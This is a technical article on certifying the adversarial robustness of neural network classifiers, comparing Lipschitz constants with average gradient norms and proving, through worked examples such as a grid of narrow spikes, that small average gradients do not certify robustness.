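# Lipschitz bounds, average gradient norms and the certification of adversarial robustness

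## Certificates, Lipschitz constants and average gradient norms

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep its prediction when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. Such a change, of size at most ε in a stated norm, is called an adversarial perturbation. In ordinary neural networks that classify images, perturbations too faint for a person to notice often change the predicted class. Certification means trying to prove that no perturbation of a given size can change a particular model's prediction.

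Most work on the problem starts from the model's sensitivity, meaning how fast its outputs change as the input changes. Two common measures of sensitivity are the Lipschitz constant, which is the function's steepest slope anywhere, and the average gradient norm, which is its mean slope over the data. The average is far easier to get, since differentiating the network once at each of a few thousand samples gives a fair estimate, whereas the Lipschitz constant depends on every possible input, including images that no camera would produce.

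### Scores, margins and norms

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin M(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The prediction is correct where the margin is positive, so an attacker who starts from a correctly classified input needs to push the margin down to zero. Because the predicted class jumps at the boundary between classes, no classifier can be Lipschitz in the strict sense unless it always gives the same answer, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in sensitivity limits. Statements about slope therefore concern the scores or the margin.

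Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm used to measure it. An L∞ bound of ε allows every pixel to change by up to ε, while an L2 bound of ε limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the norm and the radius in its definition of an adversarial example, and adds that neither norm perfectly models human perception.

The attack norm also determines which norm to use for the gradient. Close to x, a perturbation δ changes the margin by about ∇M(x)·δ, the sum over coordinates of slope times displacement. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε does best by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its slope, which lowers the margin by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute slopes. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε does best by moving directly against the gradient, which lowers the margin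 by about ε times the gradient's L2 norm. In general, the appropriate norm for the gradient is the dual of the attack norm, which for Lp attacks is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The choice of norm matters a great deal in high dimension, so a gradient norm is of little use unless the attack norm is also given. For example, if the margin has a slope of 0.01 in each of an image's 10,000 pixel values, its gradient has an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 100. An L2 attacker with ε = 0.01 can then move the margin by 0.01, while an L∞ attacker with the same ε can move it by 1.

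### Certificates and surviving attacks

A certificate is a proven radius around an input within which the prediction cannot change. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, relate certificates to attacks through the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction at x. A certificate gives a lower bound on that size. A successful attack gives an upper bound, because the smallest perturbation can be no larger than one that works. A failed attack gives no bound, because it rules out only the perturbations it tried. Brau and colleagues describe the resulting pattern in the field's history, in which researchers propose a defense and show that it withstands the known attacks, and then stronger or merely better-tuned attacks weaken it.

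Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack likewise give lower and upper bounds on a model's true robust accuracy on a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that the model still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks. If a model has a certified accuracy of 55% and an accuracy under attack of 70%, we don't know whether it is robust on the 15% of inputs that it classifies correctly under attack but that lack a certificate.

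A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model can have a large certificate for a confidently wrong answer, so certified accuracy counts only correct predictions. How robust a model is also differs from how easily its robustness can be proved. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier, for which the distance to the decision boundary has an exact formula. Certification is then trivial, but the certified radii are tiny if the margins are small. Conversely, a network may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it.

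### The steepest slope

The Lipschitz constant L of a function h is the smallest number for which

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for all pairs of inputs x and y.

On a convex domain (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points), the L in this definition equals the largest gradient norm, measured in the dual norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this for the L2 norm, and Weng and colleagues state it for every dual pair. The change in output from y to x is the sum of the changes along the segment between them. Each small step contributes at most the largest gradient norm times the length of the step, so L is at most that norm. L cannot be smaller, because at any point a very short step in the steepest direction changes the output at a rate arbitrarily close to the gradient norm there.

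If a function's domain is not convex, its Lipschitz constant can exceed its largest gradient norm. Suppose a function is defined only on the intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, with the value 1 on the left interval and −1 on the right. Its gradient is zero everywhere on its domain, but its Lipschitz constant is 10, because the output changes by 2 across a gap of 0.2. Real data sets are more like the two intervals than the whole line, since most blends of two photographs are not photographs. Networks still accept these blends as inputs, so Luo and colleagues treat a network's domain as convex.

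Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and so has no derivative at zero. Weng and colleagues show that the equality still holds if one-sided directional derivatives replace the gradient.

The local Lipschitz constant L_ε(x) is the same bound restricted to the ball of radius ε around x, so it cannot exceed L. Because the ball is convex, L_ε(x) is the largest gradient norm inside it. Either bound on the margin's slope turns a positive margin into a certificate, because a margin that falls at a limited rate stays positive for some distance around x.

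### The average slope

The Sobolev seminorm S_p averages the gradient norm over the data distribution:

S_p = (E ‖∇h(x)‖^p)^(1/p),

where E is the mean over inputs x drawn from the data and ‖·‖ is the dual norm. With p = 1 this is the average gradient norm, and with p = 2 it is the root mean square. Larger values of p give more weight to steep places. (It is a seminorm because it is zero for every constant function, not only for zero.)

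These quantities stand in a fixed order:

S_1 ≤ S_2 ≤ S_3 ≤ … ≤ L.

Each step up to S_p follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the mean of the squares is at least the square of the mean, and likewise for higher powers. The last step holds because no gradient norm in the average exceeds L. For a linear function, all the terms are equal because the slope is the same everywhere. As p grows, S_p approaches the steepest slope in the region where data occur, which can still be well below L if the function is steepest outside that region.

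For a smooth function, the local Lipschitz constant L_ε(x) approaches the gradient norm at x as ε shrinks to zero. The average gradient norm is therefore an average of local Lipschitz constants at radius zero, while a certificate covers a ball of positive radius.

A function of one variable shows how much the Lipschitz constant L can differ from the average gradient norms S_1 and S_2. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and g(x) is the score of A minus the score of B. The function g equals 1 up to x = 0.5, falls in a straight line to −1 at x = 0.51, and stays at −1 after that. The data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class is A to the left of 0.505 and B to the right, so the classifier makes no mistakes. Between 0.5 and 0.51, g falls by 2 over a length of 0.01, so its slope is −200 and L = 200. This stretch contains 1% of the data, and the slope is zero elsewhere, so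 S_1 = 0.01 × 200 = 2 and S_2 = √(0.01 × 200²) = 20.

Now make the fall steeper while keeping its total height at 2:

| Length of the steep stretch | S_1 | S_2 | S_4 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 20 | 63 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 63 | 356 | 2,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The average gradient norm does not change, because in one dimension with evenly spread data it equals the total rise and fall of the function. L grows without limit, although the classifier's decisions are the same in every row.

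Neither number describes individual inputs well. In the first row, with ε = 0.1, the input x = 0.2 is safe because the boundary at 0.505 is 0.305 away. The margin there is 1, and dividing it by L = 200 certifies a radius of only 0.005. The local constant L_ε(0.2) is zero because g is flat from 0.1 to 0.3, which certifies the full radius of 0.1. At x = 0.45 the gradient is also zero and the margin is also 1, but the local constant is 200 and the boundary is only 0.055 away, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 succeeds.

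The gap also occurs for smooth functions. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) analyse the quadratic function h(x) = ½ xᵀBx on inputs from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions. Its gradient is Bx, and S_2 is the Frobenius norm of the matrix B (the root of the sum of its squared entries). To keep the comparison fair, they take the Lipschitz constant L only over the ball of radius √d, the length of a typical input, where L is √d times the largest singular value of B. If B has rank one, its largest singular value equals its Frobenius norm, so L is √d times S_2, a factor of 100 for 10,000 input dimensions. The gap arises because the function is steep along a single direction, and a typical input has only a small component in that direction.

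### Gradients of scores, margin and loss

Papers that report an input gradient may be differentiating any of three functions, and the results are not interchangeable.

The gradient of a single score does not account for the competing classes. If two scores rise at the same rate, both can have large gradients while the difference between them stays constant. The margin's gradient, which is the difference between the gradients of two scores, is the one relevant to whether the prediction changes. Its size is informative only relative to the size of the margin, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both the margin and its gradient by 10 without changing any prediction or adversarial perturbation.

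The loss gradient is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin, and its gradient is the margin's gradient times −1/(1 + e^M). At a margin of 10, that factor is about 0.000045 in absolute value, so a margin slope of 200 produces a loss slope of only about 0.009. Confident predictions therefore tend to have small loss gradients, regardless of how the margin changes a short distance away. These small gradients can also make gradient-based attacks fail, an effect known as gradient masking.

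### Where the measures came from

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the Lipschitz constant into the subject in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples. They bounded the constant for each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, and multiplied the bounds to get one for the whole network. They noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist. Soleymani and Daneshmand (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that in networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations between layers, the network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has norm at most 1.

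Gradient penalties are two decades older and had a different purpose. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added to the ordinary training objective a term that depends on the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They wanted to improve recognition of new characters, not to defend against attacks.

*Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness* (Dohmatob, 2021) introduced the Sobolev seminorm as a measure of non-robustness. Dohmatob preferred it to the Lipschitz constant, which may be large only because the function is steep on a set of inputs too small to matter much in practice. This is a reason to treat a large seminorm as a sign of non-robustness, but it doesn't show that a small one indicates robustness.

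### Three claims about robustness

Someone who calls a classifier robust may be making any of three claims. Each has a definite value in the one-variable example with ε = 0.1.

- **A given input is safe.** No perturbation of size ε changes the prediction at this x. The claim is true at x = 0.2 and false at x = 0.45.
- **A given share of inputs is safe.** Here the share is 80%, because the unsafe inputs are those between 0.405 and 0.605. The figure does not identify them. When it comes from a finite sample, as it does for real data, it also carries statistical error.
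- **The mean loss under attack is bounded.** With the loss max(0, 1 − M), the mean is 0.005 on clean inputs and 0.40 when an attacker does the worst possible to each one. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) takes the difference between two such means, the robustness gap, as its main measure of robustness.

Counting the certificates for individual test inputs gives the certified share of that test set. A bound on the mean attacked loss gives a cruder bound on the share. Any input that an attacker can push to a margin of zero or below has an attacked loss of at least 1, so a mean of 0.40 implies that at most 40% of inputs are unsafe, while the true figure is 20%. Neither a share below 100% nor a mean loss of 0.40 shows whether the input x = 0.45 is safe.

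## Proofs: what a uniform Lipschitz bound guarantees

A Lipschitz bound that holds everywhere supports claims about the robustness of a single input, the share of safe inputs and the mean loss under attack. The proof for a single input takes a few lines, and the other two claims follow from it.

### The margin certificate

Let F(x) be the vector of all class scores, and let L be its L2 Lipschitz constant, so that ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every input and every perturbation. Suppose the network correctly assigns x to class c with margin M(x). Then no perturbation with

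‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2 L)

changes the prediction.

To prove this, pick any rival class j. The gap F_c − F_j is the dot product of the score vector with a vector of length √2 that has 1 in position c, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The perturbation moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖₂, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it shrinks the gap by at most √2 L‖δ‖₂. The margin M(x) is the smallest of the gaps, so this gap starts at M(x) or more and stays positive if √2 L‖δ‖₂ < M(x). This holds for every rival, so class c keeps the highest score.

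The √2 appears because the bound applies to the two scores jointly. If the score vector can move a distance r, an attacker closes the gap fastest by lowering F_c and raising F_j by r/√2 each, which closes it by √2 r. A separate bound of L on each score is weaker, because F_c can fall and F_j can rise at rate L at the same time. The gap can then close at rate 2L, and the certified radius drops to M(x)/(2L). For example, the scores x and −x of a one-dimensional input each have Lipschitz constant 1, and their gap has slope 2. The joint formula also gives 2, since the vector (x, −x) has Lipschitz constant √2 and √2 × √2 = 2.

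Luo and colleagues prove a version for any Lp norm, with changes in the scores measured in the same norm as the perturbation. The factor becomes 2^(1−1/p), which is 1 for L1, √2 for L2 and 2 for L∞. (An earlier passage of their review reaches √2 L by bounding the two scores separately, but that argument gives only 2L.)

Suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.4. The margin is 0.7, so the certified radius is 0.7/√2, about 0.495. A separate Lipschitz bound of 1 on each score would give a certified radius of only 0.35. Both radii exceed 36/255 (about 0.141), a common L2 test radius for small colour images with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one pixel value by 36 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by about two-thirds of a step each.

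With L = 1 and a radius of ε = 0.141, every correctly classified input whose margin M exceeds √2 Lε, or about 0.20, is certified. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs with a margin above 0.20, and once L is known, checking an input takes a single run of the network. An attacker can lower each margin by at most √2 Lε, so the mean of the loss max(0, 1 − M) rises by at most 0.20 under attack.

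The theorem still holds with an upper bound in place of L, but the radii are smaller. An underestimate of L makes the radii too large and the certificates invalid, so methods for computing L have to return either its exact value or an upper bound.

L must also be finite. It is finite for feedforward networks built from standard layers, but not for the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Variants of attention with a finite constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images.

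### Using the slope near the input

The global certificate divides every margin by the steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is flat around the input in question. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, replaced L with the largest gradient in a ball around the input. For a ball of radius R and a rival class j, let G_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇F_c(y) − ∇F_j(y)‖ over all points y in the ball, measured in the dual norm. The prediction cannot change within a distance of

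min { R, min over j of (F_c(x) − F_j(x)) / G_j(R) },

and one may choose R to make this as large as possible.

The proof integrates the slope of the gap F_c − F_j along the straight line from x to x + δ to get the total change in the gap. The slope at each point is at most the gradient norm times the length of δ. As long as the line stays inside the ball, the gradient norm is at most G_j(R), so an attacker must move at least the gap at x divided by G_j(R) to close it. The guaranteed distance is capped at R because G_j(R) doesn't bound gradients outside the ball.

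In the one-variable example of the previous section, the global constant certifies a radius of only 0.005 at x = 0.2. A ball of radius R = 0.3 around this point ends where the steep stretch begins. The gradient is zero throughout the ball, so the local theorem certifies a radius of 0.3, just short of the true distance of 0.305. With any larger R, the ball includes points where the slope is 200, and the certified radius drops back to 0.005.

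Hein and Andriushchenko expected good classifiers to be nearly constant within each class, with sharp transitions between classes. A global constant then mostly describes the transitions. In their experiments on kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, the local bounds on the slope were up to 8 times smaller than those from global constants for the separate class scores. For images, the local bounds can be smaller still, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1 and the maximum needs to cover only the part of the ball inside that range.

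The theorem also treats each competing class separately, which matters because the class with the second-highest score may not be the easiest to reach. If that class trails the top score by 0.7 and the gap has a slope of at most 1, an attacker must move the input a distance of at least 0.7 to reach it. A third class that trails by 1.0, but whose gap has a slope of up to 4, may be only 0.25 away.

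This precision takes a lot of computation. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) noted that the computation their method needs grows quickly with the number of layers. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) still used global constants to bound the margin and acknowledges that they can be conservative. Its separate bounds for pairs of classes also become slow to compute in very deep networks or with many classes (1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs).

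### Margins without a slope bound

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness, because without a Lipschitz bound it can fall to zero over an arbitrarily short distance. Brau and colleagues give an example using one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. A ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier with 56 layers, has a margin of 10.2 on this image, but the margin falls to zero at an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34 by the formula above.

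The network with the thirty-times smaller margin is thus more robust on this image. The comparison is fair because a perturbation of length 0.07 changes the ResNet's prediction, while 0.24 is a proven lower limit on the length needed to change the other network's. At the test radius of 0.141, a perturbation can therefore change only the ResNet's prediction. To lose 10.2 within 0.07, the ResNet's margin has to fall at a rate of at least 146 somewhere on the way, so the L2 Lipschitz constant of its score vector is at least 103. One image can't show how often this happens, but it does show that margins of different networks are not comparable until each is divided by a slope.

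### When the certificate is exact

For two classes, let s(x) be the difference between the scores, and suppose s has Lipschitz constant 1. The certified radius is then |s(x)|, without a factor of √2, because the bound already applies to the difference. If y is the nearest point on the decision boundary, then s(y) = 0 and |s(x)| = |s(x) − s(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖. The certified radius therefore never exceeds the true distance to the boundary, and it equals that distance only if |s| falls at rate 1 along the whole segment from x to y.

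Suppose instead that the score has slope 1 within 0.1 of the boundary and slope 0.1 farther out. At a distance of 1, the score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The certified radius is then 0.19, less than a fifth of the true distance, even though 1 is the exact Lipschitz constant. Computing L more accurately would not help, because the gap comes from the uneven slope.

A signed distance classifier avoids this loss. Its score is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, so its certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The score's gradient has L2 norm 1 almost everywhere. Brau and colleagues cite a partial converse: if a smooth score has gradient norm 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary.

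Linear classifiers have a constant slope too, and Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem is exact for them. If class j has weight vector w_j and c is the predicted class, the radius is the smallest value of (w_c − w_j)·x / ‖w_c − w_j‖ over the rivals j. The global certificate for a score vector can still be loose when there are many classes, because the input direction that determines L may have little effect on the score gap between c and the rival that sets the radius.

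### Robust classifiers with a very large constant

A small L together with a good margin implies robustness, but a large L does not imply vulnerability to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues made this point about an upper bound on L, which may be loose. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, proved that even the exact constant can be arbitrarily large in a network that is correct and safe at radius ε on every input.

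The proof assumes that any two inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so that the balls of radius ε around them do not meet. For simplicity, the network outputs a single number, and the predicted class is the one whose label (1, 2, 3 and so on) is nearest to that number.

The first half of the proof shows that a robust network exists. The target function equals c on every ball around an input of class c. It is continuous on the union of the balls because balls of different classes are separated. The universal approximation theorem says that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set arbitrarily well, so some network is within 0.1 of the target on the whole union. An error of 0.1 is too small to change the nearest label, so this network classifies every point in the balls correctly.

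The second half makes the target change steeply away from the data. We scale the inputs so that all the balls lie in the cube where each coordinate is between 0 and 1. We then set the target to −1.1 on the box where each coordinate runs from 2 to 3, and to 0.1 on the box where each coordinate runs from u to 4, with u slightly above 3. A network within 0.1 of this extended target is still right on all the balls. Its output is at most −1 at the corner (3, …, 3) and at least 0 at the corner (u, …, u). The distance between these corners shrinks to zero as u approaches 3, but the output still changes by at least 1, so L grows without limit.

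The cliff in this proof lies outside the valid range of pixel values, so restricting L to that range would remove it. But the conclusion can also hold with a cliff inside the range. If we remove all the data between 0.35 and 0.65 in the one-variable example and let the score difference fall from 1 to −1 between 0.5 and 0.5001, every remaining input is safe at ε = 0.1, but L is 20,000. The global certificate for an input with margin 1 is then 0.00005, while the local theorem certifies at least 0.15 for every input.

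### Objections to small constants

Liang and Huang also argue that forcing L to be small may reduce accuracy. They note that no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit 1/x well between 0.5 and 1, because the slope of 1/x reaches -4 there. This is a problem for predicting a number, but a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest score, and rescaling the scores changes L and the margins by the same factor. For a classifier, it therefore matters whether large margins are possible at a fixed L.

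Under Liang and Huang's assumption that inputs of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a small Lipschitz constant need not conflict with accuracy. For two classes A and B, let s(x) be half the difference between the distance from x to the nearest input of B and the distance from x to the nearest input of A. Moving x by r changes each distance by at most r, so s has Lipschitz constant at most 1. At any input of A, the distance to A is zero and the distance to B exceeds 2ε, so s exceeds ε and certifies a radius of at least ε. The same holds for B with the signs reversed. Nobody can compute s in practice, because that requires knowing every possible input of each class.

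Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, accepted that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, but found theoretical and practical limitations in the methods then used to compute the constant. The simplest method multiplies bounds for the separate layers, which can greatly overestimate the constant. In a second construction by Liang and Huang, one layer passes on only the first coordinate, multiplied by 1,000, and the next passes on only the second, also multiplied by 1,000. The product of the bounds is a million, but the network's output is constant, so L is zero.

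The absolute value |x| raises a related difficulty. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of the two weight layers then has norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2. Brau and colleagues report two results that partly address this. Anil, Lucas and Grosse used an activation named GroupSort, which sorts its inputs in small groups instead of setting negative values to zero, and can produce |x| with every layer's norm equal to 1. They proved that such networks can approximate every Lipschitz function, but the result is for bounds in the L∞ norm and doesn't carry over directly to L2. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb later proved that residual networks, which add each layer's input back to its output, can use ReLU to approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set while keeping their own constant at 1.

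Both results apply to functions with a single output. That is enough for two classes, where one score difference decides the prediction. Brau and colleagues know of no such proof for functions with several outputs.

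## Proofs: why a small average gradient does not certify robustness

Dividing the margin by an average gradient norm, S_1 or S_2, instead of by L does not give valid certified radii, although the radii would be much larger and take much less computation. An average gives little weight to regions of the input space where data rarely land, but an attacker can move an input into those regions. A classifier can therefore have zero gradient at practically every input, make practically no mistakes, and still be open to attack everywhere.

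A function that is steep only on a tiny share of the data and constant elsewhere can still fail at every input, because its robustness depends on how many inputs lie within perturbation distance of the steep set, however small that set is. Dohmatob's argument for the average gradient norm rests on such functions, which he says "could be perfectly robust", but only some of them are.

### A grid of spikes

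Suppose each input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1, the data are spread evenly over all such inputs, and every input belongs to the same class. The margin is 1/2 everywhere except in small cone-shaped spikes of radius 0.01, where it falls linearly from 1/2 at the edge to −1/2 at the centre. The centres form a grid with spacing 0.25, and each of their coordinates is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875, so there are 4¹⁰ spikes, or about a million.

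The relevant quantities can all be worked out by hand:

- **Lipschitz constant.** The margin changes by 1 over a distance of 0.01, so L = 100.
- **Average gradient norms.** A ball of radius r in ten dimensions has volume 2.55 r¹⁰, so one spike fills 2.55 × 10⁻²⁰ of the cube and all of them together fill 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The gradient norm is 100 there and zero elsewhere. This gives S_1 = 2.7 × 10⁻¹² and S_2 = √(2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 100²), about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.
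- **Clean error.** The margin is negative only within 0.005 of a centre. Halving the radius divides the volume by 2¹⁰, so the share of misclassified inputs is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.
- **Distance to an error.** The points farthest from every centre are the corners of the grid cells, at a distance of 0.125 × √10, or about 0.395.

Every point of the cube thus lies within an L2 distance of 0.4 from a misclassified point, so an attacker with that budget succeeds from anywhere. Dividing the margin by S_2 would falsely certify a radius of about 30,000, in a cube whose longest diagonal is 3.2. Dividing the margin by L gives 0.005, the true distance to the decision boundary for a point at the edge of a spike.

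Testing would not reveal the problem. A test set of 10,000 inputs has a chance of about 3 in 10 billion of containing even one point inside a spike. The measured accuracy would be 100% and the measured gradient zero at every input, which also leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. (Gradient masking in trained networks is a matter for the training experiments.)

A tiny ReLU network, with 81 hidden units, can produce a million spikes. Along one coordinate, the distance to the nearest of the four grid values is a zigzag with seven kinks, which eight ReLU units can produce. The ten zigzags sum to the L1 distance to the nearest centre, and one more ReLU unit turns that sum into a spike at each centre. These spikes are diamond-shaped instead of round. The network's S_2 is even smaller, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, yet every point is still within 0.4 of a mistake. A small average therefore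 cannot rule out such networks, though this construction doesn't show that training produces them.

No average gradient would distinguish this case from Dohmatob's reassuring one. If the round spikes had height 0.4 and radius 0.004, L would still be 100 and S_2 would still be negligible, but the margin would never fall below 0.1, so the classifier would be safe at every input and every radius.

### Why the average misses the spikes

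With spacing s and radius r in n dimensions, the general formula for the grid is

S_p^p = V_n r^(n−p) / sⁿ,

where V_n is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Narrowing a spike has two effects. The spike's volume shrinks like rⁿ, while the p-th power of its slope grows like r^(−p). When p is below the dimension n, the volume shrinks faster and S_p goes to zero. The spacing, and with it the distance from any input to a mistake, stays the same.

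The table below gives the numbers for the ten-dimensional grid with spacing 0.25. In every row, each point of the cube lies within 0.4 of a misclassified point.

| Spike radius | Clean error | S_2 | S_5 | S_10 | S_20 | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.19 | 4.4 | 21 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.019 | 4.4 | 66 | 1,000 |

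The argument also works for budgets smaller than 0.4. For any ε, we can make the grid fine enough that every point is within ε of a centre, then make the spikes narrow enough to bring S_p as close to zero as we like. For example, a grid spacing of 0.025 and a spike radius of 0.0001 put every point within 0.04 of a mistake, with an S_2 of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸.

So for p below the dimension, no positive value of S_p, however small, certifies any single input, and none gives an upper limit below 100% on the share of vulnerable inputs. A good clean accuracy and a margin of 1/2 at almost every input do not help. (Bounds on the mean loss under attack also need something more than S_p, as the next section explains.)

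This is consistent with a result by Dohmatob and Bietti, who prove that the average gradient is exactly the right measure for infinitely small attacks. For each input, they take the largest change in the output that a perturbation of size δ can cause, and then average the p-th powers of these changes over the data. The p-th root of that average, divided by δ, tends to S_p as δ goes to zero. The limit doesn't determine how small δ has to be for this approximation to be accurate. In the spike grid, with p = 2 and δ = 0.4, multiplying S_2 by δ predicts a typical change of about 0.0000065, while the true value is about 1. The prediction fails once δ is comparable to the width of a spike, and that width does not appear in S_2.

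### Morrey's inequality

Raising p above the dimension does rule out arbitrarily narrow spikes. The theorem behind this is Morrey's inequality, which Hynd and Seuffert (2018), in *Extremal functions for Morrey's inequality*, state for functions u on the whole of n-dimensional space. For p > n there is a constant C, depending only on n and p, such that

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ C ‖x − y‖^(1−n/p) (∫ ‖∇u‖^p)^(1/p) for all x and y.

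A version of the inequality, with its own constant, holds on bounded regions such as the cube, where the integral equals S_p^p when the data are uniformly distributed. The inequality limits how far the margin can fall within a distance ε, which gives a certificate for every input.

Hynd and Lindgren (2016), in *Extremal functions for Morrey's inequality in convex domains*, give the exact cost of a spike. Among functions that vanish outside a ball of radius r and reach height 1 inside it, the smallest possible value of ∫‖∇u‖^p is

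((p − n)/(p − 1))^(p−1) · n V_n · r^(n−p).

Because p exceeds n, the exponent of r is negative, so narrower spikes require a larger S_p. For n = 10 and p = 20, one spike of height 1 and radius r requires an S_20 of at least about 0.64/√r, whatever its shape, which is 6.4 at r = 0.01. A function with S_20 = 1 on the cube can't contain such a spike of radius below about 0.4.

In the table, p = 10 is the borderline, where the width of the cones makes no difference. A spike of fixed height can still bring S_10 down to zero if its profile is logarithmic instead of straight, so in two or more dimensions p has to be strictly larger than n.

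This requirement is impractical for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values, and an ImageNet image at the usual resolution has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, while gradient penalties use p = 1 or p = 2. Even raising p just above the dimension would help little. With n = 3,072 and p = 3,073, the exponent 1 − n/p is 1/3,073, so halving the size of the perturbation lowers the bound on the change by only 0.02%. An exponent of 1/2 requires p = 6,144.

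At such powers, S_p is also no longer an average in any useful sense. Its estimate from N samples lies between N^(−1/p) times the largest gradient norm in the sample and that norm itself. For 10,000 images and p = 3,073, N^(−1/p) is 0.997, so the estimate is within 0.3% of the largest sampled norm. Estimating S_p therefore has the same statistical difficulties as estimating a maximum.

In one dimension, by contrast, averages do control pointwise change. Hynd and Seuffert show that Morrey's inequality then holds with C = 1. The change between two points is the integral of the slope between them, so any drop in the function adds to the average. On the interval from 0 to 1 with evenly spread data, an input with margin M is safe within a distance of (M/S_2)² inside the interval, and if S_1 is below M, no other point of the interval has the opposite prediction. Graphs of one variable are therefore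 a poor guide to higher dimensions. On a line, a path from one side of a spike to the other has to cross it, while in ten dimensions almost every straight line between two data points misses all the spikes.

### Perturbations that leave the data

Morrey's inequality requires averaging the gradient over the whole region an attacker can reach. An average over the data covers only the places where data occur, so it does not certify robustness even when p is large.

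Take inputs with two coordinates, and suppose the second is zero in all the data, like a corner pixel that is black in every image of a set of handwritten digits. Let the margin be

M(x) = 1 − 10,000 x₂².

The gradient is zero at every data point, so S_p = 0 for every p, and the largest gradient over the data is also zero. Yet changing x₂ by 0.01 reduces the margin to zero, so every input is vulnerable. No sample of data, however large, would reveal this, because the training data don't determine the function's behaviour in the x₂ direction.

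The one-dimensional guarantee fails in the same way once the data have a gap. In the previous section's example, no data lie between 0.35 and 0.65, and the score difference falls from 1 to −1 in the middle of the gap, so every S_p is zero. All inputs are safe at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.2 an attacker can move about 14% of them across the gap's midpoint.

Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, so a moderate p would exceed their effective dimension. That would control changes from one natural image to another, but not adversarial perturbations, which can move the input in any of the 3,072 directions. The perturbed input need not be an image that the data distribution would produce.

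### Rescaling the scores

A third weakness is that the average gradient norm depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant scales the margin's gradient without changing any decision, so a small average may reflect only small scores.

Rescaling can be even more misleading for the loss gradient, which with two classes is the margin's gradient divided by 1 + e^M, apart from the sign. Larger scores can therefore make it smaller. Suppose the margin is 2 and its slope is 1:

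- Before rescaling, the loss gradient is 1/(1 + e²), about 0.119.
- After multiplying the scores by 5, the margin is 10, its slope is 5, and the loss gradient is 5/(1 + e¹⁰), about 0.00023.

The loss gradient has fallen about 525-fold, while the margin's gradient has grown fivefold and the distance to the decision boundary hasn't changed.

The effect on the average depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes, because rescaling increases the loss gradient at misclassified inputs. If 99% of inputs have a margin of 2 and 1% have a margin of −2, again with a slope of 1, the mean loss gradient falls from 0.127 to 0.050, a factor of only 2.5. On a training set that the network fits perfectly, there are no misclassified inputs, so scaling up the scores enough brings the average as close to zero as one likes.

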